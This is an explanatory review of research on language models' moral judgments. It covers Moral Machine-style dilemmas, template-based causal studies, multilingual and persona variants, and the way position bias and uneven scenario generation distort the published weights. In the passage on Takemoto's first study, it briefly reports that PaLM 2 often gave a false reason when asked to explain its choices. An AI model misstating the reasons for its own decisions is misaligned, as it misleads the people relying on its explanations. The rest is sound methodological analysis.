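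One test varied only the number of people saved and sacrificed, from one saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost. When Llama 3.2 90B read the text, its probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When it saw the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so the number of lives had almost no effect. Misreading is an unlikely explanation, because every model in the study could read the text in the images almost perfectly.

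GPT-4.1-mini rewrote all the template sentences to make them more fluent, which could have blurred the features that the template had kept apart. As a check, the researchers had another model describe the images and showed that the vocabulary grouped by moral theme, such as authority or purity. This confirms that a dilemma about purity still reads like one, but not that a harm written as a means was still a means after the rewrite.

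*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a better way of separating acts from omissions. It uses pairs of stories with the same people and the same two possible outcomes, and changes only what will happen if the agent does nothing. In one pair, a deer is badly injured and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the agent's instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers yes and then no, while someone who thinks it should live answers no and then yes. Answering no both times means preferring to do nothing, whatever happens to the deer.

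The friend appears in both versions, so this design avoids the problem with Noor's colleague. Of the eight models tested, Gemma 3 12B answered no twice in 55% of the 218 pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. The smaller Llama 3.1 did so in 49% of pairs and the larger one in 11%. These figures overstate how often this happens in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which a panel of five simulated philosophers disagreed. The models averaged about 30% on the chosen pairs and 17% on pairs drawn at random from the full pool. Doing nothing also always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that favours that word would appear to prefer inaction.

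In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had GPT-4o edit existing dilemmas so that each edit strengthened one kind of consideration. The edits spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the agent's family. The researchers reviewed the edits by hand and kept 302 dilemmas. Across 22 models, most of the resulting shifts in judgment made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. On average, the models responded most to the benefits, while 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas responded most to family ties.

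Although Sauter and Schirmer equate the average shift with the AMCE, it is a narrower quantity because the design applies edits to the original dilemma only one at a time. All three edits also favour breaking the rule, so part of each shift may come from extra emphasis on that side. A fourth edit that added an equally long argument for keeping the rule would help to separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of each edit's content.

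### Labelling stories that already exist

MoCa, by Nie and colleagues, uses 62 published moral stories instead of generated text. They compared models' answers with 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each story. The labels for five features come from the original papers: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it involved personal force, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent benefited, and whether the agent acted on the threat or on the victim. Two experts marked the passages that expressed each feature, and their selections overlapped by 84%.

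Nobody assigned these features at random, so Nie and colleagues had to justify reporting AMCEs. They argue that the combinations of features should be close to random because the stories come from several papers with different aims. They also concede that their choice of papers may have biased the estimates.

Combining stories from different papers does not make their features independent, and a small imbalance can give a weight to a feature that has no effect. Suppose that personal force has no effect on approval and that harm as a means lowers approval by 30 points. If the harm is a means in 70% of the stories with personal force and 30% of those without, comparing the two groups gives personal force a weight of −12 points. The bootstrap intervals that Nie and colleagues report do not correct this, because resampling the same stories preserves the imbalance. Adding the other four features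 to a regression would help if the set were larger, but five features with two levels have 32 combinations, which leaves about two stories for each.

MoCa is better for comparing judges than for testing the effects of features. The people and the models judged the same stories, so when GPT-4 and people approve of the stories labelled "means" at different rates, they respond differently to those stories. But the data cannot show that the causal role of the harm is the reason. Nie and colleagues found that no model clearly favoured harm as a side effect, and that of the models they tested, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's aversion to personal force. A generated set with crossed features is better for testing whether the feature itself produced such a difference, provided the text passes the checks above.

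### Stories that announce what matters

Both kinds of set have a further weakness, which Kilov and colleagues call pre-highlighting. The author has already picked out the features that matter before a judge reads the story. The author leaves out the clutter of real life, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" and "save", and ends with a question that forces a decision. Readers also assume that a writer mentions only what is relevant. OffTheRails is an extreme case because one sentence in every story explains what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, which few people would mention when describing a park renovation.

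Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes models look better than they are. Six models and members of the public listed the morally relevant features of 12 published stories, three of them from OffTheRails, and explained their verdicts. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Four of the six models beat the public at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a score equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons.

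The researchers then repeated the test with 12 new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided loaded language. This time no model beat the public. Three did worse, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win only about 41% of comparisons. The drop could come from how the new stories were written, but the models may also have seen the first set in training, and the second group of raters was mostly British instead of mostly North American.

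Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give reason to think that models notice more than their answers mention. They asked models to write checklists of what a good analysis of a moral case should cover, and compared these with checklists written by philosophers. The lists from three leading models included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had included 68% to 72%. Part of the gap may arise because asking for a checklist encourages completeness. Still, the absence of a feature from an answer is weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

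A template measures the weight a feature has when the text points it out. The same fact may carry less weight in the middle of a long email. A researcher can measure the difference by placing the same crossed versions in both a bare story and a cluttered one, which makes clutter another feature of the design. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds clutter to existing dilemmas by putting an unrelated event first and starting the dilemma with "Later". The added material has to be neutral. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which incidental emotional context shifted models' verdicts by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

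## The Moral Machine and its versions for language models

Whereas causal templates vary how an act leads to harm, the Moral Machine mostly varied who would be harmed. The website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked what the car should do. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

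In one of the site's dilemmas, two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road against the signal. The car can either stay on course and kill them or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors saw the two outcomes as pictures side by side and clicked on the one they preferred. A button opened a written description.

### How the site built its dilemmas

Each dilemma set one group of one to five characters against another. The characters came from 20 types, including doctors, athletes, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Six of the study's nine features describe the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

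The Moral Machine used constrained randomization, since most pairs in a fully randomized conjoint design would have differed in many ways at once. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two focused on each of the six character features and one entirely random. A dilemma about fitness, for instance, might have two athletes on one side and two large people on the other. The site then drew the three situational features at random. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

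An age dilemma always has a younger and an older group, and exactly one survives. If people spare the younger group in a share p of these dilemmas, the AMCE of youth is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Awad and colleagues report an AMCE of 0.49 for age, so people spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

The drawback is that the focused dilemmas seldom set one character feature against another. Someone who judges two girls against two elderly women, and then five men against two men, never has to decide how many elderly people one girl is worth. Only the random dilemma in each session could require that choice, so most of the data cannot be used to estimate how many lives people would give up to save someone younger. The 0.49 for age also averages over the car's path and the traffic signal but not over large differences in group size. Those differences would probably have lowered it, as they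 did in the earlier example with groups of one, five and nine people.

### What people preferred

The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The next strongest were for sparing people who cross legally over jaywalkers, people of higher over lower status, the fit over the less fit, and women over men. The two weakest were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues give an exact figure only for age and show the other eight in a plot. For group size, they plot a separate weight for each number of extra lives from one to four, and the weight for two extra lives is about equal to the average.

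The Moral Machine experiment also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. People spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman. The four characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Criminals ranked below dogs but above cats.

Awad and colleagues checked the three conditions an AMCE needs. The estimates were stable across the order of the dilemmas and the side of the screen an option appeared on, and they hardly changed when the analysis used the actual rather than the planned proportions of each kind of dilemma. Because there were so many answers, the standard error of the age estimate is only 0.0008.

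Visitors chose to take part, so a small standard error does not make the sample representative. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education, all the effects kept their direction and order except the preference between pedestrians and passengers, which was already one of the weakest.

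Preferences varied more between countries than between kinds of respondents. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their nine weights and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, gave youth much less weight. People in the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence, gave youth much more weight and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents in countries with stronger legal institutions penalised jaywalkers more heavily, and those in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

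Awad and colleagues call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, but they do not argue that governments must adopt them. A German ethics commission proposed rules in 2017 that forbid self-driving cars to distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young. They think policymakers who protect children no more than anyone else should expect to have to explain that choice, but shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of what the public wants.

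### Turning the game into text

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) was the first study in the language-model series. Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios by constrained randomization and wrote each one as two short paragraphs, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", that each describe the fate of both groups. For the dilemma above, the car in Case 1 continues, killing the three elderly people and sparing the passengers, and in Case 2 it swerves into a concrete barrier, killing the passengers and sparing the elderly people. In an introduction, Takemoto asked the model to picture a zebra crossing that spans two lanes and to choose the case that is "better for autonomous driving".

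*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a serious flaw in the program that generated these scenarios. The next section explains the flaw.

Translating the scenarios into text changed both how they present information and what they ask. In the pictures, a visitor had to notice the red signal, whereas the text says that the pedestrians "were flouting the law by crossing on the red signal". Visitors also had to recognise small figures as executives or athletes, which the text names outright. The question changed from what the car should do to what is better for autonomous driving, which may bring in considerations such as the reputation of the technology.

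Moral Machine visitors who opened the written description had larger weights than those who looked only at the pictures, although the direction of every effect stayed the same. A language model always reads the description, so the format may explain part of any gap between a model's large weights and the smaller human average. However, the visitors who opened the description chose to do so and may have been more attentive than the rest, so their larger weights may not be due to the text alone.

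The meaning of social status may also have shifted. Awad and colleagues did not link doctors, criminals or pregnant women to any of the nine features. Takemoto calls the corresponding feature "social value", with pregnant women and executives at the high end and criminals at the low end. People spared pregnant women unusually often and criminals less often than dogs, so including these characters can raise the weight of status even if a judge treats rich and poor the same. But Takemoto used the original study's analysis code, which may have left these characters out of the estimate.

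### From four models to fifty-two

Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model on all 50,000 scenarios and GPT-4 on 10,000, to limit the cost. These are the three largest weights for each model:

| Model | Largest weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | More lives, humans over pets, women over men |
| GPT-4 | Humans over pets, more lives, people who obey the law |
| PaLM 2 | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men |
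| Llama 2 | More lives, higher status, passengers over pedestrians |

Age ranked third for people but was not in the top three for any model. Every model except Llama 2 slightly favoured less fit characters over athletes, whereas people favoured athletes. PaLM 2 leaned slightly toward saving the smaller group, and when Takemoto asked it why, it often gave a false reason (discussed in a later section). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people overall.

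Takemoto concluded that the models' preferences mostly went in the same direction as people's, but that the models tended toward "more uncompromising decisions". Takemoto suggested that this could be because training rewards confident predictions and because the training text comes largely from Western sources. The models' strong preference for sparing women troubled Takemoto because it conflicts with norms of equal treatment.

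*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the comparison to 52 models, including the four from the first study. Most of the smaller and older models answered 50,000 scenarios, most of the newer ones answered 10,000, and OpenAI's o1 answered 5,000. The study used the same text format and method of generating scenarios as the first.

The table shows the weights of several models on four features. A positive weight means the model leaned the same way as people. The article gives the human weight for gender as 0.1 in one passage and 0.3 in another, so the second column shows each feature's rank among the nine weights in the original study rather than the human weights.

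| Feature | Rank among people | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 1st | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | above 0.7 |
| Fit over less fit | 6th | −0.1 | −0.1 | about −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Women over men | 7th | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 in the last version |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 8th | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

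GPT-4's weight for saving more lives was also above 0.9. By the formula for paired groups, a weight of 0.9 means sparing the same side in 95% of the relevant dilemmas. Ahmad and Takemoto call these values near-deterministic. OpenAI's o1-mini came close to 1.0 for saving the larger group, so it almost never chose the smaller one.

These values don't show that GPT-4 gives more weight to numbers than a typical person does. Suppose that three quarters of people always spare the young and one quarter always spare the old. Their combined weight for youth is 0.5. A single model that always spares the young has a weight of 1.0, twice as large, even though it decides exactly as most of those people do.

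*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) provides evidence that models' choices differ from people's partly because models lack the disagreement found among people. The experiment used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, while models answered Moral Machine dilemmas. The models' choices became less certain overall and moved significantly closer to people's. Most of the added uncertainty was mutual information, meaning that copies of the same model with different parts switched off disagreed with one another, while the uncertainty within each copy barely changed. The copies therefore resembled a population of judges with fairly firm but different views, which could also produce the milder averages seen in people.

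Some of Ahmad and Takemoto's results are hard to interpret as moral outlooks. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a weight of 0.7 for sparing people who obey the law, but later versions had a weight near zero. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with a weight of −0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians with a weight of 0.7. Llama 3.1 8B preferred to save the smaller group (−0.3), as PaLM 2 had done. Gemini's reversal may be partly due to the prompt's format.

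Newer versions of a model did not always match people more closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to the human weights than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further from them than Claude 3 Haiku. Ahmad and Takemoto conclude that proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters come relatively close to human judgments, and that larger open models come closer than smaller ones. They add that many models overemphasize particular principles, and that a carmaker would have to balance the quality of a model's judgments against the computing power a large model needs.

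### Model size and closeness to people

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, turned the relation with size into a formula. The study covers 75 configurations of models from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration can be a different size of a model, a different version, or the same model with extended reasoning switched on. Standard models answered 10,000 scenarios and reasoning models 5,000. Takemoto combined each model's nine weights into a single distance D from the human weights, a measure that a later section examines, and fitted it against the number of parameters S:

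D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Because the exponent is small, the distance shrinks slowly as models grow. A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. The formula predicts a drop of about 56% from the smallest model in the study to the largest, which has 3,700 times as many parameters.

The formula accounts for half the variation between models (R² = 0.50), so two models of the same size can still differ a good deal, though the larger models clustered more tightly around the line. The shape of the curve is less certain than the trend, because a logarithmic curve fitted almost as well (R² = 0.47).

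Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially small models. Takemoto's final regression predicts the logarithm of the distance and includes a term for reasoning (−0.156) and an interaction between reasoning and size (+0.057 for each tenfold increase in size). For a model with 8 billion parameters, these coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 21%, as much as a tenfold increase in size does. The reduction is about 11% at 70 billion parameters and disappears at around 550 billion. The standard errors are wide, so these figures are rough.

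Takemoto found no further effect of a model's release date after accounting for size and reasoning, but cautions that 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. The sizes of proprietary models are estimates from the literature, because the companies do not publish them. Larger models also tend to be trained with more computing power and better methods, and comparing finished models cannot fully separate the effects of these from the effect of size.

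Takemoto concludes that scale "systematically predicts moral judgment capabilities" and recommends that developers of safety-critical systems prefer larger models or ones with extended reasoning. "Capability" here means how closely a model's judgments match those of the average Moral Machine visitor. Takemoto acknowledges that these visitors were mostly from Western countries, that the human average is not a universal moral standard, and that nobody has yet shown that a closer match makes for better judgments in practice.

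### The dilemmas in 107 languages

Takemoto's series used English prompts and a worldwide human average. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked whether a model's choices depend on the language of the question. They wrote 460 short English dilemmas about a car with failed brakes and translated them with Google Translate. Each dilemma appeared in 107 languages with its two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. Crowdworkers rated the translations in 44 of the languages.

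Jin and colleagues kept the six character features and dropped the three situational ones, partly because the words "swerving" and "keeping going" affected the models' answers. The prompt contains just the two groups, for example a boy and an elderly man, and starts the answer with a phrase about whom the car should save. For each feature, they report the share p of choices that favour one side, such as the young, instead of the AMCE, 2p − 1. Any gap between a model and people is half as large in shares as in AMCEs, so Jin and colleagues' distances are not comparable with Takemoto's.

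The study tested 19 models and scored each on a scale from 0, for perfect agreement with people on all six features, to 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.25 per feature. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from people. It chose to spare humans over animals every time and was nearly as one-sided on other features, as GPT-4 was in the Takemoto series. Llama 3.1 70B came closest, with shares between the extremes on most features, and differed from people mainly on gender.

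The language of the question affected every model's verdicts, least for Phi-3.5 MoE and most for Gemma 2 9B. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over animals, but it gave animals more weight in a group of languages that includes Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which includes Hungarian and Kazakh, it showed no preference between fit and unfit characters.

Jin and colleagues expected models to be further from people in less widely spoken languages, but found no such pattern for most models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, but 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. This result depends on a rough match between the two sets of data, because the human answers are sorted by country and the models' answers by language. The researchers linked them using estimates of how many people speak each language in each country, so Spanish prompts stand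 for both Spain and Mexico. A faulty translation would also look like a change in the model's preferences.

A model's answers may vary with language, but not in the way people's answers vary. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested this for the United States in English, China in Chinese, Japan in Japanese and Mexico in Spanish. They replaced the Moral Machine's car with a robot that must decide whom to help first, such as three dementia patients or one, a child or a grandparent, or a chief executive or a homeless patient. Nobody dies in these scenarios, but whichever side the robot helps second suffers a real loss.

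Their human benchmark is how strongly each country favours one side compared with other countries in the Moral Machine data, on a scale from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00, although Japanese visitors still preferred to save more lives. A model that follows these differences should favour the larger group less often in Japanese than in English.

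Across 57,600 decisions, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite mostly failed to follow the differences between countries. Calibration was nearly twice as strong for decisions in Western languages as for those in Chinese and Japanese. Models often chose the larger group so consistently that no difference between countries could appear. Asking the model to reason first sometimes worsened the results. Only prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures helped fairly consistently. Ng and Kasneci conclude that changing the models is likely to work better than changing the prompts.

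Ng and Kasneci acknowledge two limits of the design. The study pairs each language with its own country, so it can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of naming the country. They also assume that differences between countries in whom people would spare carry over to whom they would help first. This seems plausible for the order of the countries but less so for the size of the gaps between them.

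None of these studies covers a model released in 2026. The newest model Takemoto names is DeepSeek V3.2, from late 2025, and the four models in Ng and Kasneci's study are older.

### Models that answer as someone else

Researchers can also vary the judge by giving the model a persona, an instruction to answer as a person with a certain background. In a persona version of the Moral Machine, models' decisions changed substantially between personas, and on critical choices they shifted more than people's do. The persona's politics had the greatest influence on the direction and size of the shifts.

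Among the 492,921 human visitors who filled in the Moral Machine's survey, by contrast, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion each had only a small effect on the nine weights. When Awad and colleagues split the visitors into two groups on each of these characteristics, such as conservatives and progressives, both groups leaned the same way on average on all nine features. A model that changes its answers a great deal when told to be conservative exaggerates a difference that is small among real visitors. Hung and colleagues' simulated respondents also got the size of human effects wrong.

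## How option order, labels and wording distort the weights

The models in Takemoto's studies answered every question with "Case 1" or "Case 2". A model may favour one of these because of its position in the prompt (position bias) or its label (label bias). People have such biases too, so the Moral Machine website randomised which outcome appeared on the left, according to *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), the archive for Takemoto's first study.

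### How a position bias becomes a weight

Suppose a judge answers "Case 1" to 100 dilemmas between humans and pets without reading them. If Case 1 spares the humans in 50 of them, the judge spares each group 50 times, so the bias cancels out and the AMCE of being human is 0. If Case 1 spares the humans in only 25, the judge spares pets 75 times and the AMCE is −0.5. A judge that reads every dilemma and prefers pets could have the same AMCE.

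More generally, let q be the share of dilemmas in which the judge answers "Case 1" regardless of the content, and let a be the share in which Case 1 spares humans. The judge then spares humans in qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) of the dilemmas, and because the AMCE is twice this share minus one,

false weight = (2q − 1) × (2a − 1)

The product is zero if either factor is zero. The researcher can't control q, but counterbalancing sets a to 0.5.

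Counterbalancing does not recover a preference hidden by position bias. In a balanced design, a judge that answers by position in half the dilemmas and spares the humans in the other half has a weight of 0.5, but would have a weight of 1.0 if it always answered from the text. A small weight can therefore mean a weak preference or frequent answering by position.

### The uneven dilemmas

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2, using 50,000 dilemmas and the original settings. Their weights were almost identical to Takemoto's. About 80% of the answers were usable, and 53% of those were "Case 1".

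They then varied the prompt in three ways without changing the dilemmas. One version swapped the labels, so the text printed first was labeled "Case 2". Another swapped the texts but kept the labels in order. A third replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

With the new labels, almost every weight changed sign, because the model now answered "(B)" nearly every time it gave a usable answer. But a judge that always picks the second option should have weights of zero, so Oh and Demberg counted how often each level appeared in each position. They found that Takemoto's program had distributed the levels unevenly.

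The table gives their counts for the six character features. The last two columns, calculated from the counts, show the weight each feature would get from a judge that always answers "Case 1", on the original dilemmas and on a balanced set that Oh and Demberg generated later.

| Level that people favoured | Case 1 spares it | Case 1 spares the opposite | Weight, original dilemmas | Weight, balanced dilemmas |
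|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 6,256 | 2,086 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Humans | 2,039 | 6,278 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Young | 2,071 | 6,385 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| High status | 6,237 | 2,070 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Fit | 6,109 | 2,094 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Women | 2,126 | 6,249 | −0.49 | −0.01 |

For species, the calculation is (2,039 − 6,278) / (2,039 + 6,278) = −0.51, so a judge that always picks the first option, without reading the scenarios, seems to have a strong preference for pets. This figure uses plain counts of answers and leaves out any weighting in the published analysis. A judge that always picks the second option gets the same weights with the opposite signs, which is why the switch to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed Llama 2's apparent preferences.

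The problem was worse for two situational features. In all 24,831 dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, each group appeared in the same position every time, as did the outcomes in which the car swerves or stays on course. A judge that always gives the same answer would therefore get a weight of 1 or −1 on these features, and no analysis of the answers can separate their effects from the effect of position. Only legal crossing avoided this problem, because lawful and unlawful pedestrians appeared about equally often within each case.

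Oh and Demberg attribute Llama 2's original weights to the same imbalance, but the formula suggests it explains only part of them. Answering "Case 1" 53% of the time would produce false weights of about 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, whereas Ahmad and Takemoto report that Llama 2 favoured men by more than 0.1. Something else contributed, unless the model chose "Case 1" much more often in the gender dilemmas than elsewhere.

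The imbalance better explains GPT-4's published weight of −0.1 on fitness, which had looked like a small disagreement with people, who favour athletes. On the balanced dilemmas, GPT-4 answered "Case 1" 33% of the time and "Case 2" 59% of the time, a lean of about 0.29 among usable answers. If it leaned the same way on the original dilemmas, the lean would have added a false weight of 0.29 × −0.49 = −0.14 on fitness. Oh and Demberg found no clear preference on fitness in the balanced dilemmas.

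### What was left after rebalancing

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each level was equally likely to appear in either position, and ran eight models on the new dilemmas. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, answered "Case 2" in 96% and 99% of dilemmas. Their weights on many features were close to zero, as they should be in a balanced design when a model almost always picks the same position. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5 split their answers almost evenly between the two cases and had clear preferences on several features. Many of the weights still differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had published.

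Oh and Demberg next tested whether four open models kept their answers when the prompt changed. They used eight prompts, each with both sets of labels, for 16 formats. Besides the original and the two swaps, two prompts used different separators between instructions and dilemma, one ended the instructions with a question, one asked which case was better "for you", and one told the model never to start its response with "I".

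Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the dilemmas. Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%, Mistral 7B for 0.01% and Llama 2 7B for none. These figures make the models look less consistent than they are from one format to the next, because one different answer among the 16 makes a dilemma count as inconsistent. A judge with an independent 13% chance of changing its answer in each of the other 15 formats would also stay constant on only about 12% of dilemmas, and adding formats would lower that figure further. Some answers would also have changed if the same prompt had been repeated, because the models answered with some randomness, but Oh and Demberg didn't measure how often.

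For Llama 3.1 70B, changing the separator changed about 11% of the answers, swapping the texts changed 19% and swapping the labels changed 37%. In one format, Llama 2 changed 97% of its answers, far more than the 50% expected from guessing, because it had mostly chosen "Case 1" in the original format and always chose "(B)" in the new one.

The two swaps distinguish position bias from label bias. A judge that follows the content chooses the same text after either swap. A judge that follows position changes its choice only when the texts swap places, and a judge that follows the label changes it after either swap. Mistral changed 10% of its choices when the labels swapped and 78% when the texts did, which fits a judge that follows position. Although Oh and Demberg describe this as a preference for a label, a model that preferred a label should also have changed most of its choices when the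 labels swapped.

Another test used about 1,000 dilemmas for each character feature, with only that feature differing between the groups. A judge failed on a dilemma unless it gave the same answer to the original prompt and both labelled versions of the new prompt. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time, since three coin tosses agree only a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 70B failed on 16% of the dilemmas about species and 22% of those about the number of lives, so its preferences for humans and for larger groups held up well. Its failure rate was 45% for status, 59% for both age and fitness, and 70% for gender. Mistral also failed least often on number (30%) and species (36%).

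Oh and Demberg conclude that the models aren't capable of complex moral reasoning. As a control, they gave the models questions with an obvious answer, where one option was to kill a group and the other was to spare it. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the format. Llama 2 chose correctly 90% of the time with "Case" labels but only 51% with letters, no better than guessing.

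The control shows that a failure to understand the task did not cause the larger model's changing answers on the dilemmas. The changes need not show poor moral reasoning either. A judge who thinks gender should make no difference may choose between a man and a woman by coin toss or by position. The judge's answers would change often, but the weight on gender would stay at zero, which is the right weight for that view. Frequent changes are more worrying on features where a model appears to have a strong preference.

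### Whether later Moral Machine studies fixed the problem

Ahmad and Takemoto kept the first study's method and mention neither rebalancing nor Oh and Demberg's findings. They also reused the first study's results for its four models, so at least those four sets of weights come from the uneven dilemmas. In the 2026 study of 75 configurations, Takemoto cites the first study for how the dilemmas were made and does not mention rebalancing either.

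Takemoto comes closest to replying in one sentence of the 2026 paper's limitations. It cites Oh and Demberg for the point that other prompts might give different numbers, and adds that the direction of the trends should stay the same. This addresses the wording of the prompt but not the placement of the levels. The public archive lists only one version of the code, from September 2023, before Oh and Demberg's work. It is unclear from the papers whether Takemoto corrected the program in a later copy.

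Some published weights look like the result of a bias toward answering "Case 2". A judge that always gave that answer would have a weight of −0.50 for saving more lives and 0.51 for sparing humans. Ahmad and Takemoto report corresponding weights of −0.4 and about 0.6 for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model. PaLM 2 showed a similar pattern, favouring humans, women and smaller groups. The resemblance does not prove that position caused these weights, since a model could have the same preferences for other reasons.

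The imbalance may also affect the finding that larger models are closer to people. In Oh and Demberg's tests, smaller models tended to answer by position or label more often. Because the dilemmas are uneven, a bias toward "Case 1" looks like a preference for pets and the elderly, and a bias toward "Case 2" looks like a preference for smaller groups and people of low status. Either bias moves a model's weights away from those of people. Larger models could therefore seem closer to people partly because they respond more to the text, even if their moral preferences are the same. Running the same models on balanced dilemmas would show how much of the improvement this explains.

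Researchers could correct the weights for the six character features without asking the models new questions. They would calculate how often a model spares humans when Case 1 is the option that spares them, do the same for Case 2, and average the two rates with equal weight. For the judge that always answers "Case 1", the rates are 100% and 0%, so the average is 50% and the weight is zero. The corrected weights would be less precise, because the rarer placement has only about 2,000 dilemmas per feature. The correction cannot work for passengers and pedestrians or for swerving, because one placement never occurs.

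### Changes in the way of asking

Balancing the order of the options does not remove the effects of wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, measures how much verdicts depend on how a story is told and how the question is asked. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the posts, either blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or giving no verdict.

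For each post, they took the majority verdict from three runs as the baseline and then counted how often a change to the story or the prompt produced a different one:

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as different weather or one sentence removed | 7.5% |
| Same events told from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
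| Same instructions moved to the system prompt, which sets a model's standing instructions | 22.5% |
| Story alone, with no instructions | 55.0% |

The small edits probably had a slight effect of their own, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as harmless because the models also disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of unchanged posts. That figure includes every post where any of three runs differed, while a verdict counts as changed after an edit only if the single new answer differs from the majority. With two possible verdicts, a single rerun of an unchanged post would differ from the majority only about a third to two thirds as often, in roughly 3% to 6% of posts.

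They also conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets of figures come from different mixtures of posts. They tested the prompts on a smaller set of posts, chosen so that each of four verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, 56% of the baseline verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller set therefore had a larger share of posts on which models' verdicts change easily, and the figures of 22.8% and 22.5% would probably be lower in the full collection.

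The 55% for the story alone also includes some sorting error, because the models answered with free-form advice and a second model sorted it into the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of 100 answers, they agreed on 66%. However, random sorting errors are unlikely to explain why the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% with the usual instructions to 9.2% without them.

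A change in verdicts can leave a feature's weight untouched if it affects all stories equally, but a change this large limits what the weight can be. Suppose half the narrators shouted during the quarrel and half stayed calm. If the model blames 9.2% of narrators overall, the gap in blame rates between the two groups can't exceed 18.4 points, even if the model blames no calm narrators. If it blames 38.2%, the gap could reach 76.4 points. The same feature may therefore seem far less important when the model gives advice than when it has to assign blame.

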